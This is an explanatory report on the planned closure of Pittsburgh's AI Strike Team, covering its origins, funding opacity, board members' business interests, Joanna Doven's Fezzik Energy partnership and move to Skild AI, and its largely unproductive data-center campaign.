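# The End of Pittsburgh's AI Strike Team and the Departure of Joanna Doven

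## What was the AI Strike Team, and why was it formed?

On 30 November 2026, Joanna Doven announced that the AI Strike Team, the coalition she founded to bring artificial intelligence companies, investment and jobs to southwestern Pennsylvania, would close by the end of the year. She is leaving for Skild AI, a Pittsburgh company that builds AI models to control robots, according to *Pittsburgh's AI Strike Team is winding down its campaign* (Crow, 2026) and *AI Strike Team to 'wind down' by year's end* (Jad, 2026).

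The group drew its members from business, universities, organized labor and civic bodies. It started work in January 2025 and was planned to last 24 months. Some newspapers, including the Altoona Mirror in *Pittsburgh pushes to become global AI capital* (2025), call it the "Strike Force". It grew out of Bakery Square, an office and retail development in Pittsburgh's East End where Google has its local offices, and out of a complaint about the region's economy that long predates the current AI boom.

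### Strong research, few jobs

Pittsburgh lost its steel industry in the early 1980s but kept its universities. U.S. News & World Report ranks Carnegie Mellon University's AI program first in the country, and the university's researchers pioneered the driverless car (Babcock, 2025, *Pittsburgh aims to capitalize on AI boom*). The University of Pittsburgh ranked third in the country for federal medical research grants in 2022 (Katz and Doven, 2024, *How Pittsburgh Can Lead the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*).

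Pittsburgh's overall standing is less clear. Babcock reported that the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, ranked the city seventh among nearly 200 AI hubs. *Mapping the AI economy*, which Brookings published in July 2025, sorts 195 metropolitan areas into six tiers by their AI talent, innovation and adoption. It put Pittsburgh among 14 "emerging centers" and Philadelphia among 28 "star hubs", as Fontaine (2025) noted in *New report lauds Pittsburgh region for AI talent, innovation*. Seventh place seems inconsistent with that tier and may refer to a single measure.

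Pittsburgh's research assets "are not yet yielding top-flight job creation", Alan Berube of Brookings told an audience in the city, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pennsylvania's innovation economy remains challenged*. CBS News' *Can the "AI Revolution" translate into a success story* reported that the region had lost jobs and people since the COVID-19 pandemic, and that Ohio had won a $20 billion microchip plant of the kind Pittsburgh wanted. *Capturing the next economy* (Andes, Horowitz and colleagues, 2017), a Brookings study of Pittsburgh's rise as an innovation center, had already tied the city's wider prosperity to much closer work between university researchers and large local employers. Bruce Katz, who co-wrote that study, later helped Doven write her program.

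Startups were the other half of the complaint. In spring 2025 the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette gave three examples:

- Mach9 Robotics, which makes AI map-making software, spun out of Carnegie Mellon in 2021 and set up in the Bloomfield neighborhood. It moved to San Francisco in 2024 after raising more than $12 million in venture capital.
- Solstis, an AI software startup founded by graduates of both universities, was expected to go the same way, to be nearer its lead investor.
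- Agility Robotics, whose co-founders met at Carnegie Mellon, kept a small Pittsburgh office but put its factory in Salem, Oregon, 2,600 miles away. The company planned to employ 500 people there.

Only the first of these is a completed departure, and in Agility's case it was growth that went elsewhere. In the two software cases, the attraction was money. Doven told the Pennsylvania Press Club in summer 2025 that too many of the state's best companies "still migrate west for late stage capital", according to The Keystone's *Pittsburgh AI czar says Steel City, Keystone State uniquely positioned*. Larry Pileggi, a Carnegie Mellon professor and co-founder of the power-grid software firm Pearl Street Technologies, said investors typically push new firms to move to California early. He told Trotter (2024), in *A stroll down 'AI Avenue'*, that his own firm had stayed because the local pool of talent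 had improved.

Venture investment in the city also reached a record $999 million in 2024, according to Babcock. Young firms could start in Pittsburgh and raise early money there, but the investors for the next stage were elsewhere. The problem the founders named was therefore real, but narrower than a general flight of companies.

### From a departing tenant to a strike team

Doven has described the AI Strike Team as a response to the medical device maker Philips Respironics leaving Bakery Square. Axios' *Pittsburgh aims for AI boom with "strike team"* (2025) quotes her as saying that after the company left, "it was time to pivot and think big." The dates differ slightly from her account.

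In early May 2024, Walnut Capital, the developer that owns Bakery Square, announced a working group called "AI Avenue" together with tenants, neighboring technology firms and community members. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Move over Google* (2024) reported that Walnut Capital had just signed leases with three AI companies. Philips did not announce its exit until June, when it said it would move 500 jobs from Bakery Square to its suburban sites starting at the end of that year.

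Doven was then a strategy consultant for Walnut Capital, the landlord. She said in June that the firm had discussed Philips's future about six months earlier and had already concluded that the company had none at the site. "The future is the emerging AI companies," she told the Mon Valley Independent in *Philips Respironics moves could net more workers* (2024). Philips held 210,000 square feet there on a long lease and was looking for subtenants. The AI campaign therefore began, at least in part, as a plan to fill office space. According to The Keystone, Doven has also said that she persuaded her clients to brand the building as an AI hub when offices stood empty after the pandemic.

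AI Avenue is the developers' name for a one-mile stretch of Penn Avenue from Bakery Square to the headquarters of the language-learning company Duolingo. A week after the announcement, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *What's Next in AI* (2024) called the idea "essentially a slogan". The same article raised the worry that success could make Pittsburgh as expensive as Austin or Seattle. Todd Reidbord, Walnut Capital's president, replied that this could take 30 years at the city's rate of growth. Donna Jackson, who runs a neighborhood group in Larimer, next to Bakery Square, went to the first meeting and welcomed the initiative. She wanted it to bring jobs for local young people.

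Walnut Capital's managing partner counted 26 companies on the street in June 2024, and Babcock gave the same number in October 2025. Between those dates, Doven put the number at 20, including the innovation hub of Sheetz, a convenience store chain, according to Axios' *Upgrades aim to unite Pittsburgh's AI Avenue* (2025). The counts are evidently loose, but they show that the cluster already existed when it got its name.

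By September 2024 the street-level brand had grown into a regional program. Katz, by then at Drexel University, and Doven published an essay that Walnut Capital and the working group had commissioned. They called for a federal AI campus built around the Army's AI unit at Bakery Square, secure rooms for classified work, a drive to attract large technology and defense companies, and new data centers powered by the region's natural gas. The essay contained nearly everything the AI Strike Team later proposed. The first AI Horizons summit took place at Bakery Square on 14 October 2024 (Pittwire, *Pitt and Carnegie Mellon Are Collaborating With NVIDIA*), with Governor Josh Shapiro among the speakers.

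The AI Strike Team launched in late January 2025, though press accounts disagree about when it began. WPXI's *AI Strike Team adds multiple local CEOs to leadership board* gives January 2025, while Crow traces the launch to the 2024 summit. The Butler Eagle's *A strike team aims to make Pittsburgh a top tech city*, from spring 2025, says the group was "formed two years ago", which would mean 2023, before the working group had been announced. The reporter may have mistaken the group's two-year term for its age. Most of the disagreement is over what counts as the beginning, since Doven says the working group became the AI Strike Team. January 2025 is the date that fits the 24-month term, which would then end almost exactly when the group is due to close.

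### Founders and aims

Doven led the group as executive director. The local television station's launch report, WPXI's *AI Strike Team launches featuring local experts*, names four other members:

- Don Smith, chief executive of RIDC, the Regional Industrial Development Corporation
- Andrew Moore, chief executive of the defense startup Lovelace AI and a former Google executive
- Jay Katarincic, founder of the investment firm Magarac Venture Partners
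- Shane Shaneman, an AI strategist in the federal business of the chipmaker Nvidia

Moore's and Katarincic's firms were both tenants of Bakery Square. WPXI also reported a bipartisan advisory committee but did not list its members. The Butler Eagle identified one co-chairman, Rich Fitzgerald, who directs the Southwestern Pennsylvania Commission, a ten-county planning body.

The AI Strike Team's main goal was to make southwestern Pennsylvania a top AI hub by 2028. In February 2025, Axios described the hope as "tens of thousands" of jobs. By April, the Post-Gazette was reporting a goal of 100,000 tech jobs, without a deadline or a definition of a tech job. The group planned to operate for only 24 months, so it would close about a year before anyone could judge whether it had met its 2028 goal.

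Data centers were the most urgent item. These are buildings full of computer servers, and those used for AI need a lot of electricity, plus water or another means of cooling. Fitzgerald said the ideal site was 20 to 100 acres of vacant land with power, water and broadband within reach. A fair number of old steel properties fit that description, and the riverfront at Aliquippa, a former steel town, was a prime target.

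The launch came a week after the announcement of Stargate, a national venture in which OpenAI, SoftBank and partners planned to spend $500 billion on data centers and related infrastructure over four years. The AI Strike Team named its own site-preparation effort "Operation Stargate Pittsburgh", and Doven said the group wanted to be "ahead of the puck". The name was good publicity, but it could suggest a link to the national venture, and WPXI reported that there was no direct connection.

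Data centers alone could not have met the jobs target. When Amazon announced $20 billion for two Pennsylvania data centers in June 2025, Shapiro expected 10,000 temporary construction jobs and 2,400 permanent ones, according to Babcock. At that rate, 100,000 permanent jobs would take more than forty such investments. Most of the jobs had to come from companies moving in or growing, so the plan also included a nationwide recruitment drive, workforce training and an effort to attract venture capital funds. The group was also working on what it called a "competitive compute" policy, which would offer cheaper computing power to AI firms that chose to grow in Pennsylvania.

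To support defense work, the group also planned to seek funding for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), according to Axios' *AI company expands headquarters in Bakery Square* (2025). Companies need these secure rooms to handle classified material, but small startups can rarely afford them. By July 2026, a California company, Aalyria Technologies, had signed up for a new SCIF at Bakery Square, the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2026) announced.

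By the summer of 2025, Doven had settled on physical AI as the region's specialty. The term covers AI that senses and acts in the material world through a machine, such as a driverless truck, a warehouse robot, or an arm that learns to hang up laundry. She argued that a software firm can hire anywhere, but a company that builds robots has to be near the factories, shipyards and power plants where it will test and use them. She told the press club that nobody in a shared San Francisco office can try out a robot that inspects nuclear plants.

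The argument is reasonable, and it answers the worry about firms moving west better than an appeal to loyalty would. But a physical AI company that needs a factory can build it outside Pittsburgh, as Agility, which makes warehouse robots, did in Oregon. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, had a different doubt. He told Babcock that robotics "is a slow field that makes slow progress", which is a difficulty for a campaign with two years to run.

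### What a group like this can do

The AI Strike Team was a private advocacy group that later came under a statewide nonprofit. It had no public authority, but it could bring people together, pitch the region to companies, lobby lawmakers and generate publicity. Doven described the publicity work to the Post-Gazette as "putting out AI signals" to show that the region was open for business.

Bringing developers together may be more useful than it sounds. Doven told Axios that developers along Penn Avenue normally compete, and she credited the AI working group with getting them to plan around a shared goal. She was assessing her own project, but this is at least a plausible use for such a group.

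The group could not grant permits, change taxes or write regulations. "If they're pitched to with land, power and permitting, they will come," Doven said of AI companies in February 2025. Making that pitch was her job, but landowners controlled the land, utilities and power producers controlled the electricity, and state and local governments controlled the permits. When the group wanted better lighting along Penn Avenue, its home street, it had to apply to the state. Burdelski (2025) reported in *Pittsburgh City Council approves Bakery Square expansion* that Bakery Square's own expansion had to wait for Pittsburgh City Council, which unanimously approved the zoning change in July 2025, nearly a year after the city's planning commission backed it.

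## What was announced on 30 November 2026, and who will take over the work?

Doven announced on Monday, 30 November 2026, that the AI Strike Team would finish its operations by the end of the year and pass its remaining priorities to the leaders and organizations "best positioned to carry them forward", Crow reported that day. The group did not say which priorities it meant or who would take them on.

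Her stated reason was that the goal "was never to build another permanent organization." She said the group's purpose was to create momentum, close gaps and get things done.

Doven will soon become director of business at Skild AI, where her job will be to speed up the commercial use of the company's newest model, S1, in industries around the world. According to Jad, the group would disband by the end of the year "as" Doven joined Skild, which links the two events in time but does not establish that one caused the other.

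### Doven's next employer

*Why Are There Robots at the Airport?* (Gratzinger, 2026) reports that Deepak Pathak and Abhinav Gupta, both on the Carnegie Mellon faculty, founded Skild in Pittsburgh in 2023. Pathak is the chief executive. Skild is building a single model, which it calls a "robot brain", to run many kinds of robot on many tasks, whereas robot software has usually been written for one machine and one task. Skild's work is a clear example of the physical AI that Doven had been promoting as Pittsburgh's specialty.

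Skild AI's valuation has risen very fast. In July 2024 the company closed a $300 million round at a valuation of $1.5 billion, with Carnegie Mellon among the investors, according to Latham & Watkins (2024), the law firm that advised it. On 14 January 2026, Skild AI's *Announcing Series C* (2026) announced another $1.4 billion, in a round led by SoftBank, and a valuation of more than $14 billion. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round* (2026) noted that this was more than triple the company's value seven months earlier. The valuation was still current in mid-September, when Crow (2026) reported in *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* that the company had raised over $2 billion in total.

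Wessling (2026), in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, gave a lower total of nearly $1.7 billion, which is the sum of the 2024 and January 2026 rounds. Skild called those rounds Series A and Series C, so the lower figure probably leaves out a Series B.

Skild's sales are growing but remain far behind its valuation. In September 2026, ten months after its first commercial deployment, the company said its recurring revenue run-rate had reached $100 million, according to Popa (2026), in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*. A run-rate projects a recent period's revenue over a full year, so Skild may not have earned $100 million in any twelve months. Its 2025 revenue was around $30 million. Much of that presumably came from pilots or other earlier contracts, since the first commercial deployment would date from about November 2025.

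Skild's January valuation is about 140 times its September run-rate, so investors are paying for sales the company has yet to make. Doven's new job is to help Skild make those sales.

She will have existing work to build on. Popa reported that Skild's software was running on hundreds of robots at more than 60 companies, up from eight earlier in the year. In March, Skild AI (2026) announced partnerships with two large robot makers, ABB Robotics and Universal Robots, to use its model in factories. Gupta told Crow that the software was also used in warehouses, data centers and Tokyo cafes.

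Pittsburgh International Airport is testing four-legged robots, which it showed to the press on 29 September. Up to four will patrol parts of a terminal, checking the air and looking for spills and full trash bins. Each has its own area and zones it must not enter. The airport is still evaluating the robots, and Skild installs and monitors them, so they are still some way from being a product that a customer can run alone.

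### What S1 can do

Skild launched S1 in August 2026. Its main selling point is that a robot can learn a new task from one video of a person doing it. Popa's examples are potting a plant, brewing coffee and assembling a kit. The sequences can run for more than ten minutes.

The usual way to teach a robot model a new task is to collect many demonstrations and then adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior. S1 instead takes the video as an input and acts on it without changing its weights, according to Nvidia, a Skild investor and partner. This technique, called in-context learning, resembles including a worked example in a question to a chatbot. Skild estimates that one video can replace roughly 380 training examples.

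Skild reports that S1 scores 96% on tasks it was trained on and 66% on new ones. The Rundown AI (2026), a newsletter, pointed out that the score counts steps and includes help with recovering from errors, so it doesn't show how often a robot finishes a whole job unaided.

The difference can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that the score were the chance of getting each step right, and that a job had ten independent steps. At 96% a step, the robot would complete the job without a mistake about two-thirds of the time. At 66%, it would do so less than 2% of the time. Real steps are not independent, so these are not estimates of S1's performance, but a factory manager would want to know how often the robot completes a whole job before buying it.

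More data still helps. The Rundown AI noted that Skild got better results from a larger set of demonstrations than from a single video. It also cited a competitor, Generalist, which reported 83% success after briefly retraining its model on five minutes of data from the task. The newsletter advised showing the robot the task, measuring how it does, and then collecting more data where it fails.

Skild's best evidence from a customer fits that advice. The company tested S1 at an Nvidia factory in Houston, where its earlier model had needed three days of data collection to reach 95% accuracy. Gupta told Crow that three hours of data were enough for S1, and that accuracy had since reached 98.9%. If those figures measure the same thing, errors fell from one in 20 to about one in 90. That is a substantial gain in a real factory, though three hours of data is much more than one video. Nvidia is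 not a typical customer, because it has also invested in Skild and supplied the computing systems on which Skild built S1.

Gupta made these remarks at the 2026 AI Horizons summit, which Doven led, about ten weeks before she announced her move. He said S1 should be ready to install in 2027. Most of the $100 million run-rate must therefore come from earlier versions of the software. Doven will join just as the company tries to sell the tested model widely.

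From 20 January 2027, the European Union's new Machinery Regulation will cover machines with "self-evolving behaviour" for the first time. Popa thinks the regulation was written with models that perform tasks absent from their training data in mind. Whether it applies to S1 is debatable, because S1's weights do not change when it watches a video, but Skild will need to resolve the question before it sells S1 in Europe.

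Doven is also moving from a campaign that promised jobs to a company whose product can do some of them. Gupta says that Skild is building technology to augment human work, not to replace it. That is the seller's intent, but the effect on employment will depend on how buyers use the technology.

### Planned end or early closure?

In January 2025, WPXI described the AI Strike Team as a "24-month initiative", and Axios called it a two-year initiative in early February. Doven's remark about not building a permanent organization is consistent with what the group told reporters at the start. The time limit came before her decision to leave, and the closing date is within about a month of the end of the original term.

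The main reason for doubt is that the group expanded and renamed itself at the halfway point. On 1 January 2026 nine new members joined its leadership board, and it began calling itself "Strike Team 2.0". WPXI wrote that it was "rebooting" and looking to "2026 and beyond". An organization with one year left has little obvious need for a new name and a much larger board, and some of the new members may well have expected it to continue.

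But this evidence is weaker than it looks. "2026 and beyond" is the television station's phrase, not a quotation from Doven or from a published plan, and 2026 was the second half of the original term. A bigger board could have helped with a final year of lobbying and recruitment, or with finding people to hand the work to. Two of the new members, the dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science and the president of Team Pennsylvania, come from institutions that could take over some of it.

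The 2028 target is even weaker evidence. It appears in the same Axios article as the two-year term, so the two didn't match from the start.

The AI Strike Team's end was probably planned. A budget or work plan for 2027 would be a good reason to reconsider, as would a funder or board member saying that the group had intended to continue. The leaders may have considered an extension and decided against it, or Doven's new job may have made the original end date easier to keep. The timing fits both possibilities, and anything more definite would be guesswork about motives.

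The group seems to have planned the handover much less than its closing date. It had known since its launch roughly when it would close, yet it entered its last month without naming anyone to continue its work.

### Who could take over?

Any list of successors is inference at this stage. Someone could continue parts of the program, including finding data center sites, recruiting companies, helping local startups, and running the annual summit. No single organization in the region is an obvious choice to do all of this, and the most likely candidates are busy with changes of their own.

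**The Pittsburgh Technology Council**, the region's technology trade association, is the most natural organization to take over the work on physical AI. On 3 December, three days after Doven's announcement, its chief executive, Audrey Russo, confirmed that it was taking in the Pittsburgh Robotics Network, a nonprofit industry group (Crow, 2026, *Pittsburgh Technology Council absorbs the Pittsburgh Robotics Network*). The network's federal funding had ended, and its executive director, Jennifer Apicella, had announced in October that she was leaving.

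The network will keep its name and have its own board, led by a founding member, Kevin Dowling. The Technology Council will take on most of its staff, though Russo would not say how many. She was also talking to other leaders in physical AI about joining the board. The network gives the council an existing structure for some of what the AI Strike Team did. But the council is still absorbing the network, and the network's board still has to be filled, as the AI Strike Team looks for organizations to take on its priorities.

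By the time of the merger, the Robotics Network had lost its main source of support and its director, but its members still learned which body would take it over, who would lead the board and what would happen to most of the staff. The AI Strike Team has so far given less detail, although it had a fixed term and more time to prepare.

**The Pittsburgh Regional Alliance**, a business-backed group that markets the region to employers, would be the closest match to take over company recruitment. Its chief executive, Stefani Pashman, is nearing the end of her nine-year tenure, according to Litvak (2026) in *Stefani Pashman's tenure as CEO of the Pittsburgh Regional Alliance is ending*, published eight days before Doven's announcement. The region is therefore losing two of its most prominent promoters at about the same time. A new chief executive might welcome a ready-made AI campaign or have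 other plans.

Carnegie Mellon already shares some of the work. The university and the AI Strike Team presented a sports technology showcase together at the university's Robotics Innovation Center on 22 April 2026, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Powering the Future of Sport* (2026). The organizers also drew on the university's entrepreneurship center for a related startup competition, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Showcases the Next Era of Real World AI*. The university could plausibly continue with events and startup support, but finding land for data centers or lobbying for faster permits would suit it less.

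On 21 April 2026, **Team Pennsylvania** joined the state government, seven research universities and the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center in launching a network to turn university research in AI and quantum computing into practical uses for the state's main industries, according to Team Pennsylvania's *Keystone AI + Quantum Factory* (2026). The network addresses the old complaint that Pittsburgh's research produces too few jobs. But because it serves the whole state and has to be fair to seven universities, it cannot easily campaign for one region against the others, which was much of the AI Strike Team's purpose.

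City government looks like a weaker candidate. In mid-November, *How Pittsburgh's new CIO plans to balance cybersecurity, AI pilots* (Crow, 2026) described a difficult budget outlook for the city and uncertain funding for its startup programs, while local nonprofits and private startups were announcing job cuts. Any organization that takes on one of the AI Strike Team's priorities will need staff and money, and local organizations are short of both.

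Most likely, several organizations will each take on the work closest to what they already do. That would keep some projects going, but nobody would have Doven's job of pitching land, power, talent and startups as a single package to companies and politicians. Dividing the work could succeed if the organizations coordinate, but the AI Strike Team's founders set it up partly because they thought the region's institutions did not cooperate enough.

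The AI Horizons summit is the most visible part of the work with no known successor to run it. The group has not said whether there will be a summit in 2027 or who would organize it. The summit is older than the AI Strike Team, so it could continue without the team. The Technology Council has some of the necessary experience, since it worked with the Robotics Network on the 2026 Robotics & AI Discovery Day, an annual showcase. But Russo said the council was still working out what to do with Discovery Day, and it may not want to take on a second large AI event until it has decided.

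## Who ran the AI Strike Team, who paid for it and what stake did they have?

Doven led the AI Strike Team throughout, first as executive director and later as chief executive. It is much harder to find out who employed her and who funded the group.

### No public accounts

Press accounts disagree about what kind of body the group was. The Keystone called it "the city's AI Strike Team", while Pittsburgh Magazine's *Pittsburgh Didn't Just Join the AI Boom* called it a "public-private task force". The difference affects how easily the public can trace its funding, because the council votes on a city body's budget and residents can request its records, while a private group generally has no such duties.

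The "city" label may come from the earlier working group, which Doven told The Keystone had included city, county and state officials. Their participation would not by itself have made the group city-owned, and businesses later took the lead. *Introducing the Network Connectors Committee*, a page about the partners of the Allegheny Conference, the region's main business and civic association, describes the AI Strike Team as an "organization" with an "industry-led board". The Conference identifies RIDC as a private nonprofit and another partner, InnovatePGH, as a public/private partnership, but gives no legal form for the AI Strike Team.

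How much outsiders can learn about the AI Strike Team depends on its legal form. An independent nonprofit normally files a yearly tax return that anyone can read, while a private company's return is confidential. If a larger nonprofit housed the team, its figures may be included in that organization's accounts but not listed separately. Web searches for foundation grants, nonprofit status, county authority minutes and a fiscal sponsor (a nonprofit that handles money for someone else's project) found no budget, staff list or donor. The searches did not cover tax filings or Pennsylvania's company register, which are the best places to look next.

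The AI Strike Team seems to have been a small operation with some funding. Doven was both the spokeswoman and the press contact for a 2025 startup competition, according to Ben Franklin Technology Partners' *AI Horizons Planning Committee Launches Inaugural Statewide AI Pitch Challenge* (2025), and a group with a large staff would probably have given the second job to someone else. WPXI reported that the group also commissioned a study of what AI could be worth to western Pennsylvania's economy, which somebody presumably paid for.

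Sponsors of the events that the group helped to run included state agencies and Bakery Square itself, but these sponsorships don't show who paid Doven or covered the group's costs between events. In early 2025 Axios reported that the group would seek "public and private funding", but this was for AI infrastructure, not for the group's own budget.

### Doven's career before 2025

Doven is a Carnegie Mellon alumna, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Deploys the Future of AI*, but her career has been in politics and publicity. She spent eight years in city government and served as press secretary to Mayor Luke Ravenstahl. She later founded Premo Consultants, which KDKA Radio's *Doven challenging Hallam for at large council seat* described as a marketing, public relations and government relations firm.

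In 2023 Doven ran against Bethany Hallam, a fellow Democrat, for an at-large seat on the Allegheny County Council. CBS News' *Joanna Doven announces run for at-large county council against Bethany Hallam* reported that Doven presented herself as a pragmatic progressive and consensus builder, and called Hallam an obstructionist. Hallam replied that she had made the council relevant again. Doven lost the primary on 16 May, and Hallam kept the seat that November, according to Ballotpedia's *Joanna Doven*.

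A year after that defeat, Doven was a consultant to Walnut Capital, promoting AI Avenue. The work was mostly persuasion, which suited her background. She told Babcock the idea for AI Avenue was a "light bulb moment" that came when she noticed a flurry of technology leases in the area and wondered whether anybody was paying attention.

It is unclear whether Walnut Capital remained Doven's client after January 2025. The answer would help show how independent the regional campaign was of the landlord that had started it and still stood to gain. The CBS News report that introduced the AI Strike Team to viewers also featured Walnut Capital's Greg Perelman discussing Hellbender, a robotics manufacturer that was expanding into empty space on AI Avenue. *Pittsburgh Powers the Future of AI* (2025), a post on the blog of the Bakery Square property, also promoted the street and the summit held there.

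### The 2026 board

Babcock counted 13 members in October 2025, among them Mark Henderson, a vice chancellor of the University of Pittsburgh. Nine more people joined on 1 January 2026, when the group became "Strike Team 2.0", which may have brought the total to 22. WPXI named the new members and their posts. The interests in the table are inferred from what each organization does, not from any member's stated reason for joining.

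| Sector | New member | How the organization could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | Toby Rice, chief executive of EQT | Gas sales to power plants that serve data centers |
| Energy storage | Joe Mastrangelo, chief executive of Eos Energy Enterprises | Battery sales to data centers and the power grid |
| Large technology company | Michael Pohl, Google's local site lead | Skilled staff, computing capacity and a welcome for related businesses |
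| Health technology | Shiv Rao, chief executive of Abridge, whose AI turns medical conversations into clinical notes | Skilled staff, investors and cheaper computing |
| Banking | Mike Keslar, president of BNY Pennsylvania | Business from a growing regional economy |
| Investment | Sunil Wadhwani, AI investor and co-founder of Mastech | Higher value for local AI companies |
| University | Martial Hebert, dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science | Research money, and jobs and funding for its graduates' startups |
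| Workforce training | Rob Cherry, chief executive of Partner4Work | Demand and funding for training programs |
| Statewide economic development | Abby Smith, chief executive of Team Pennsylvania | Progress on its own AI programs |

Six of the nine members came from business or investing. None held elected office or led a union, although the Allegheny Conference lists labor among the sectors represented on the board. Earlier members may have included a union leader.

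A bank gains a little from almost any growth in its region, and it would be a stretch to call that a conflict of interest. EQT has a much more direct interest because a large data center runs day and night, and a gas plant built to serve it would be a steady customer close to EQT's wells.

But Doven and Katz were already arguing for gas-powered data centers in 2024, and Doven told Axios in February 2025 that Pennsylvania must "leverage its natural gas". Rice joined the group eleven months later, so EQT most likely joined a campaign that already agreed with it. Its presence could still have made the group less willing to consider other sources of power or a smaller build-out, but there is no public record of the board's discussions to test that.

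EQT may also have an interest in land. *5-Town residents pack zoning meeting over data center concerns* (Brown, 2026) reported in July that EQT Ventures LLC held an exclusive option to buy a former Wheeling-Pittsburgh Steel property in Allenport, south of Pittsburgh. More than 80 residents went to a zoning meeting to oppose a possible AI data center. If EQT Ventures belongs to the gas producer, as its name suggests, EQT could gain from the site as well as the fuel. However, the option doesn't require EQT Ventures to buy the property, and the article doesn't connect the AI Strike Team with Allenport.

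Google's interest includes a sister company, Waymo, the driverless taxi business also owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The AI Strike Team had courted Waymo before Pohl joined the board. According to Pittsburgh Magazine, the group researched what Waymo needed from a city, including parking, charging, airport access and support from local officials. Waymo then kept its cars at Bakery Square, so the landlord benefited too. Recruiting companies was the group's purpose, and it always helps the company recruited, but much of the benefit went to businesses already close to the campaign.

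Some founding members had similar interests. The group had made secure rooms for classified work a priority from the start. In July 2026 RIDC, whose chief executive was a founding member of the group, announced that it would build one with Parallax Advanced Research for $10 million, according to Senator McCormick's office (2026). RIDC is a nonprofit with no shareholders, and several local companies said they would use the room, so RIDC's interest and the region's seem to coincide.

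### Doven and Fezzik Energy

On 8 February 2026 the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette named Doven as a partner in Fezzik Energy, along with the land developer Chuck Betters and the attorney Jonathan Kamin. *Beaver Valley becomes data center target* (Litvak and Jad, 2026) reported that Fezzik was trying to attract data centers to former J&L Steel sites in Midland and Aliquippa, on the Ohio River.

The AI Strike Team had been promoting the Aliquippa riverfront for data centers since its first weeks. By February 2026 at the latest, the head of this regional coalition was also a partner in a private company that could profit from a project there. Cleanview, a commercial tracker, lists Fezzik as the developer of a planned 496-megawatt data center in Aliquippa, which would use roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. The listing still needs to be checked and does not confirm a firm plan.

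Doven's two roles are even harder to separate in Midland. Litvak and Jad quoted her as executive director of the AI Strike Team when she discussed a Midland project. She said it was similar in scale to one planned in nearby Shippingport, where a Texas developer wants to build as many as three buildings with two million square feet of space. She also said she had been in frequent contact with Midland's mayor and borough council, who had asked many questions. It is unclear whether this was Fezzik's project, or whether she approached the council for the coalition, the company or both. Council members might reasonably give more weight to advice from a regional coalition than to a developer's sales pitch, so they would have needed to know whom she was representing.

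Litvak and Jad reported both roles without alleging wrongdoing. Doven held no public office, so the disclosure rules for officials would not normally have applied to her. Web searches turned up no disclosure of the partnership before the newspaper reported it, no sign that she had stepped back from the group's work on the two sites, and no reply from her about holding both positions. She may well have told the board and the two towns privately.

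The order of events matters most. If Doven joined Fezzik because the coalition could not find a developer for the old steel sites, the partnership might have been a way to restart a stalled project. If she already had a share when the coalition made Aliquippa a prime target, its members and the public had a stronger reason to want to know about it. Fezzik's founding date, the size of her share and whether she will keep it after she joins Skild AI are unknown.

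### Expertise and accountability

There is a good case for letting interested parties run a group like this. They know things that a city's planning staff may not, such as how much gas a site can get, how long a grid connection takes or what a robotaxi company looks for in a city. They can also pay for the work and have a reason to take part. A board with no interested parties would have fewer conflicts of interest, but its members would probably know less and get less done.

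Elected bodies also keep the final decision. Doven told Litvak and Jad that it was "up to local communities and commissioners to decide" whether they wanted a data center.

Much can happen before a council votes, and its right to vote may not be enough if private parties have already influenced the terms. DeSmog's *Data Centers Are Poised to Engulf a Pennsylvania Town* (2026), a four-month investigation by a news site critical of the fossil fuel industry, found that developers had used their access to officials in the borough of Archbald to help shape its zoning rules. The AI Strike Team had no part in that case. In Shippingport, some residents first learned of the planned data center from a notice about seismic testing near their homes.

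Local leaders have their own reasons to keep projects quiet. Dwan Walker, mayor of Aliquippa and borough manager of Midland, told Litvak and Jad that "in the beginning, you're cloak and dagger" because another town might take the project. Governor Shapiro supports data centers too, but he has complained that developers leave communities uninformed. He wants developers to meet strict transparency standards in return for faster permits and tax credits.

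Voters could not remove the AI Strike Team's board for breaking a promise about jobs, as they could a mayor. People who live beside the proposed sites also face noise and a possible effect on house prices, which the new board members' companies do not, and none of the nine joined to represent those residents.

The need for expertise justifies having EQT or Google on the board, but not keeping the group's funders and its leaders' business interests out of public view. The AI Strike Team could have published both without losing any member's knowledge or revealing which companies were looking at a site.

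## Did its campaign for data centers succeed?

Developers are now building very large data centers in western Pennsylvania, along with gas plants to run them. The AI Strike Team called for both in early 2025, but there is little sign that it brought any of the big projects to the region. Stargate, the venture it named its campaign after, went to Ohio. The team's favored site, the Aliquippa riverfront, still has no announced tenant.

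### Operation Stargate Pittsburgh

The idea behind the campaign was sound enough. Developers are in a hurry, so a region that has already found land and checked the power and water should beat one that starts looking when a developer calls. The AI Strike Team wanted to start with cleaned-up industrial sites. According to the Butler Eagle's *'AI is the new steel'*, Fitzgerald thought each of the ten counties in his planning commission probably had two or three prime sites, which would make 20 to 30 in all.

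Butler County put forward several sites. Mark Gordon, its chief of economic development, suggested the 35-acre former Armco II site in Butler, which already had power infrastructure, and land along Interstate 80. It is unclear how many other counties offered sites or how the group ranked them. Aliquippa is the only target Axios named at the launch.

The group may have been looking for sites that were too small. Fitzgerald's ideal was 20 to 100 acres, but several developers who have since come to the region wanted far more. One of them, Switch, is planning a campus in Beaver County more than ten times the size of the Armco II site.

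Axios also reported that the coalition would announce "concrete projects by March" 2025. There is no sign that it did. In April the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette listed three data center projects announced in western Pennsylvania since January: TECfusions in Westmoreland County, Fort Cherry in Washington County and Homer City in Indiana County. All three were to run on natural gas, as Doven had urged. But TECfusions bought its land in the month the AI Strike Team launched, and Homer City's owner and building contractor announced that project themselves on 2 April. The newspaper interviewed Doven for the article but did not describe any of the three as her group's work.

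The Aliquippa project has moved slowly. A year after the launch, Litvak and Jad found that Fezzik Energy, in which Doven is a partner, was still trying to attract data centers to old steel sites there and in Midland. In August 2026, *Data center industry expands hopes in Western Pa* (Engel, 2026) listed both towns among the places where developers or landowners had "expressed hopes" of building. No tenant or start of construction at Aliquippa has been reported since.

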